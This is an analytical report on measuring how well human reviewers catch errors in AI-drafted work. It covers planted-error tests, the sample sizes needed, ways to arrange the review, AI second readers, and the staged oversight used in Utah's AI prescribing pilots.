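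## How to test and arrange the review

None of the laws that require human involvement also requires measuring what share of the AI's errors the human catches. A firm could measure this in a few weeks from its own files, and a regulator could demand the result from every firm it supervises.

### A test in ordinary work

Suppose an advice firm has 25 advisers who each review 20 AI-drafted plans a day. The firm plants errors in some drafts it has already checked. Half are wrong statements, such as a fee of 0.2% where the true fee is 2%, and half are omissions, such as a missing tax charge. The altered drafts go into the advisers' normal queue. Advisers know that the firm runs tests, but not which drafts are tests. As soon as an adviser finishes reviewing a test draft, the firm replaces it with the correct version, so no client receives a planted error. Airport security runs similar tests, using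 software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

For a random subset of files, the adviser also writes down a recommendation before seeing the AI's draft. This helps explain why the adviser missed an error. If the adviser independently picks the same overpriced fund as the AI, more checking time won't fix the problem. If the adviser first picks the right fund and then approves the wrong one, they probably deferred to the draft.

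An outside expert then audits a random sample of what clients received, mixed with the AI's original drafts, without being told which is which. Lijo proposes this kind of blind audit for measuring time saved, but it can also test the review.

To compare the review with the AI alone, the auditor only needs to check the drafts that the adviser changed, because the rest are exactly as right or wrong as before. The net benefit is the number of drafts corrected minus the number spoiled. The auditor still needs to sample the unchanged drafts to find the errors the adviser missed.

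The firm can also calculate whether the review is worth the time. In Lijo's accounting, a step that slows work but reduces errors is worthwhile only if the harm from an error that gets through outweighs the extra time spent per error removed. For example, a five-minute review that lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.95% takes 5,000 minutes per thousand plans and removes 10.5 errors, or about 476 minutes per error. That time is well spent if a wrong plan would cost the client a year's pension contributions, but not if somebody can fix it with a phone call.

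### Planting errors that resemble real ones

Test errors that are too easy to find inflate the catch rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and it took several attempts to produce harder ones. Deleting text made the errors harder to find. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

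Deleting a fact from a document is harder than it looks. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they mapped in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, a panel of AI models approved only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the rest failed because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. If a firm tests an adviser by deleting one sentence about a client's debts, the debts may still appear in a table on the next page, and the firm may wrongly mark the adviser down for not reporting them as missing.

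The answer key needs checking too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from public collections with the transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. They built their key from the transcripts instead. A financial firm could similarly build its key from the client's bank statements and questionnaire rather than from a plan written by a senior adviser.

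Someone must also decide in advance how serious each error is. Two AI graders working without a written rubric agreed on severity barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate run with a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66.

Finally, the planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or the test could overstate the catch rate on an ordinary Tuesday.

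### How many cases

If a system's error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − q)^k. When that chance falls below 5%, a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is lower than q. Solving for k gives

**k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q**

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | 352 |
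| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 0.85% row uses the error rate from Lijo's example below which checking costs more than it saves. A firm that wants to stop checking would first need to audit 352 drafts, all on the same kind of task, and find no errors.

This test is demanding even for a good system. An AI with a true error rate of 0.4% would produce 352 clean drafts only about a quarter of the time. The firm could instead plan for a larger sample and allow a few errors. One error in about 560 drafts, or two in about 740, supports the same conclusion. But the firm has to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed beforehand, because it will eventually get a passing result if it keeps auditing until it does.

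The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 40% of them, the firm needs about 880 clean audits instead of 352. An audit of a given size is therefore much weaker evidence when the same tired people who did the review carry it out.

Estimating a catch rate takes different arithmetic. If reviewers catch a share d of n planted errors, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

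**d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)**

If the firm plants 100 errors and its advisers catch 40, the standard error of the catch rate is 0.049, so the 95% confidence interval is 40% plus or minus 9.6 points.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 61% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

A hundred errors are enough to distinguish a serious review from a nominal one. They are also enough to show that advisers catch one kind of error more often than the other, if the difference is large. If advisers caught 30 of the 50 wrong statements and 10 of the 50 omissions, the 95% confidence intervals for the catch rates would be 46% to 74% and 9% to 31%.

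The firm needs 5,000 drafts to include 100 planted errors at a rate of one in every 50. Its 25 advisers review that many drafts in ten working days. Each adviser sees only about four planted errors, so the result describes the team, and the firm can't fairly use it to rank individuals. Giving every adviser 100 planted errors would take about a year. The true interval is also somewhat wider than the formula implies, because one careless adviser accounts for several misses.

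Measuring the spoil rate takes the most cases because the rate has to be so low. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, review does more harm than good when it spoils more than about 0.4% of correct drafts. Ruling that out takes about 750 correct drafts, with none spoiled in review.

Showing that the review does more good than harm takes even longer. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary drafts the advisers correct 20 errors and spoil 10 good drafts. The net gain is 10, but its margin of error is 1.96 × √(20 + 10), or about 11, so the true net benefit could be zero. With 4,000 drafts and the same rates, the gain is 40 with a margin of about 21, and the firm can be fairly confident that the review helps.

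### Arranging the work

A firm that finds a low catch rate can try several changes. The evidence for most of them is limited, which is a good reason to repeat the test after each one.

#### Judging first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can't simply adopt the AI's answer, but people defend their own answers. The German bankers, who judged each loan first, seem to have worsened more of the AI's recommendations than they corrected.

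Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it raises the catch rate from 40% to 60% and the spoil rate from 1% to 3%. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the net number of errors removed per thousand drafts rises from 113 to 159. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the net number falls from about 10 to 1 or 2. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why judging first suits unreliable systems better than reliable ones. It also takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

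A lighter version seems more promising. Before opening the draft, the adviser spends two minutes listing what any plan for this client must contain, then checks the draft against the list. With the list, the adviser has specific items to look for if the draft omits something.

#### Links to sources

Links from figures to their sources help even a reviewer who bears the full loss. In Lijo's model, if the links cut the average search from five minutes to one, the share of drafts that go out wrong falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. At an AI error rate of 5%, checking time also falls, from 8.9 minutes to 3.4. Closer to the threshold, easier checking can make the reviewer spend more time, because some checks that weren't worth doing before become worthwhile.

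Lijo has not tested this prediction on people. Links also don't help reviewers catch omissions, since a missing fact has no link. But adding links is a sensible first step, because a firm can do it without persuading anyone to be more diligent.

#### Warnings and confidence colours

Colours that mark the AI's confidence could show the reviewer where to look, unlike a general warning, if they track the AI's errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the software marks 100 drafts amber for low confidence. A reviewer with Lijo's search curve who spends five minutes on every draft finds about 32 of the errors. In the same total time, the reviewer could spend 20 minutes on each amber draft and a little over three on each of the others. The reviewer would then find about 39 errors if 30 of the 50 were in amber drafts, but about 27 if only five were, which is worse than ignoring the colours.

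The firm should check how many of the AI's errors fall in green drafts before showing the colours to anyone. Even accurate colours could lead reviewers to miss more of the errors in green drafts. Clinicians missed more conditions when an AI withheld some of its predictions, and a green mark is more reassuring than a missing prediction.

#### Caseloads and pay

Lijo's fully responsible reviewer needs 8.9 minutes per draft when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, so can handle 54 drafts in eight hours without a break. A quota of 100 drafts leaves 4.8 minutes for each, which lowers the catch rate from 83% to 62% and more than doubles the share of drafts that go out wrong, to 1.9%. Real reviewers also tire, so the sensible limit is lower than 54. A cap gives reviewers time to check carefully, but they may just finish early instead.

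This is a reason not to tie pay to volume. Paying a salary with no file target removes the reward for speed, as does scoring reviewers on something other than the number of cases they clear. A firm that wants to reward good checking could base bonuses on planted-error tests, as long as it counts both missed errors and good drafts spoiled. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors but spoils 2% of its good drafts adds a net 14 or so errors per thousand drafts. One who catches 30% and spoils 0.1% removes about two. A bonus based only on catch rate would favor the first reviewer, even though that reviewer increases the number of errors. Since a few weeks of testing can't rank individuals reliably, a team bonus would be fairer.

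### An AI as second reader

An AI can cheaply read every draft in full. In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors for about $0.30 per paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems combined caught 93.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find those 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been right, since the papers presumably had real flaws of their own, but nobody knows how many. An AI also did the scoring, and a human only spot-checked it. At 51 comments per document, a firm's reviewer would have a second set of AI output to check.

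All eleven systems missed the same seven errors out of 100, and all seven were omissions. Multiplying the systems' miss rates suggests that only about one error in 6,500 would have escaped them all if they had missed errors independently. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, so their misses were unlikely to be fully independent. Running one model three times on the same papers also found no additional errors.

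#### Why catch rates don't multiply

The same problem arises when the second reader is a person. Suppose there are 50 wrong statements and 50 omissions. An AI reader catches 45 of the wrong statements and 5 of the omissions, or 50% of all errors. A human reader catches 40%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 30 errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 100), and together they would catch 70.

| What the human catches | Wrong statements both miss | Omissions both miss | Caught by at least one |
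|---|---|---|---|
| 30 statements, 10 omissions | 2 | 36 | 62 |
| 10 statements, 30 omissions | 4 | 18 | 78 |

The table assumes that, within each kind of error, the human's catches are independent of the AI's. In the top row, the human is good at catching the same kinds of errors as the AI, so the human often finds what the AI has already found. In the bottom row, the human has the same 40% catch rate but is good at catching the kinds the AI misses. Two readers who tend to miss the same errors catch fewer together than their separate rates suggest, and a firm can discover this only by testing both on the same planted errors.

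This points to a division of labour in which software checks what the draft contains and the professional concentrates on what it lacks.

#### Getting an AI to notice what is missing

Fox and colleagues partly fixed the problem by having the AI first list the facts established in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Rewording the question, taking votes and optimising prompts automatically did not produce usable detection of omissions. A version of the procedure that used a series of separate checks flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that used a single long prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

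If 100 of 1,000 notes are missing a fact, the separate checks would find about 25 of them and raise about 24 false alarms. The single prompt would find 37 and raise 56 false alarms. The separate checks also name the missing fact, so a doctor can settle most alarms in seconds. On ten notes where the separate checks and the best ordinary AI judge disagreed, a physician on the research team agreed with the separate checks every time.

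Neither version is close to replacing a person, since both miss well over half of the flawed notes. They also miss omissions when the fact appears elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section leaves out a finding that the summary mentions. A doctor who sees "no omissions found" may stop looking, so showing the AI's flags only after the doctor has finished reviewing the note would be safer.

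### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health begin prescribing acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI prescribes only topical medicines and passes other cases to clinicians.

The Utah company in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) starts with full review and relaxes it in steps. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or was escalated to a clinician. To advance,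 the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

The table gives the highest error rate that would still be plausible after each stage, at 95% confidence. It treats every disagreement as an AI error and assumes that reviewers spot every error. The last row also assumes 500 prescriptions a month and a random sample.

| Stage | Cases reviewed | If reviewers find no errors | If agreement is exactly 95% |
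|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Patients 101 to 500 | 400 | 0.75% | 7.2% |
| Monthly sample | 50 | 5.8% | No target announced |

(KSL's account has about 500 further patients in the second stage, which would lower the 0.75% to 0.6%.)

An AI that prescribed wrongly for one patient in ten would therefore have about a 6% chance of meeting the first agreement target by luck. A first stage with no serious adverse events rules out only rates above 3%, which is not very informative for acne creams, where such events should be far rarer.

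Stage three is much weaker in any single month. If five of the month's 500 prescriptions were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with errors that patients notice. Six months of samples with no errors would together rule out an error rate above 1%, as long as the company didn't change the AI during that time.

#### What agreement measures

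The bigger weakness is the assumption that reviewers spot every error. If the AI is wrong for 10% of patients and the physicians together catch only 40% of those errors, they will disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. The AI then has a nearly 80% chance of meeting the 95% target, even though about six wrong prescriptions reach patients. High agreement can therefore result from inattentive reviewers as well as from a good AI.

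Disagreement is also ambiguous. An earlier Utah pilot, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, lets an AI renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its decisions to renew, and that the figure rose to 97% after a second physician's review. That AI would miss Nolla's target with one reviewer but meet it with two. The second physician may have corrected the first one's mistakes, or may just have been more willing to agree with the AI.

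Utah has set stricter targets in a pilot with the company Legion, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Physicians review the first 250 renewal requests before the prescription goes out and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree on more than 99%. If the AI only just passed, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.6% in the first stage and 1.6% in the second, far below the figures for Nolla. The same doubt about reviewers applies to both pilots.

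#### Would continuous review be better?

Before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in several pilots. Individual patients lose protection when a physician no longer approves each prescription beforehand and can stop it, because sampling prescriptions a month later can only help future patients.

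But continuous review protects patients only when reviewers catch errors, and their attention is likely to fade after hundreds of acceptable acne prescriptions. Carefully reviewing a tenth of the cases could reveal more about the AI than glancing at all of them. Staged oversight seems reasonable for a low-risk treatment, if the early stages establish that the AI is safe.

The pilot could test this better with little extra work. One of the two physicians in the first stage could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's. The company could also add fictional patients with unsafe AI prescriptions to the queue, such as a patient who mentions being pregnant but is prescribed a drug that doctors avoid in pregnancy. Fifty such cases would show whether the physicians agree with the AI even when it is wrong.

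The state can ask for this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month pilot, bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm, and lets auditors vetted by the state validate the statistics. The office's director told KSL that the monthly reports include the number of patients served and any outcomes observed. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If an independent auditor had found no errors in 10,000 representative cases, that would put the error rate below 0.03%, a far stronger result than the first 500 patients can provide. It would be useful for the state to publish how many of the 10,000 cases the AI got wrong and who checked them.
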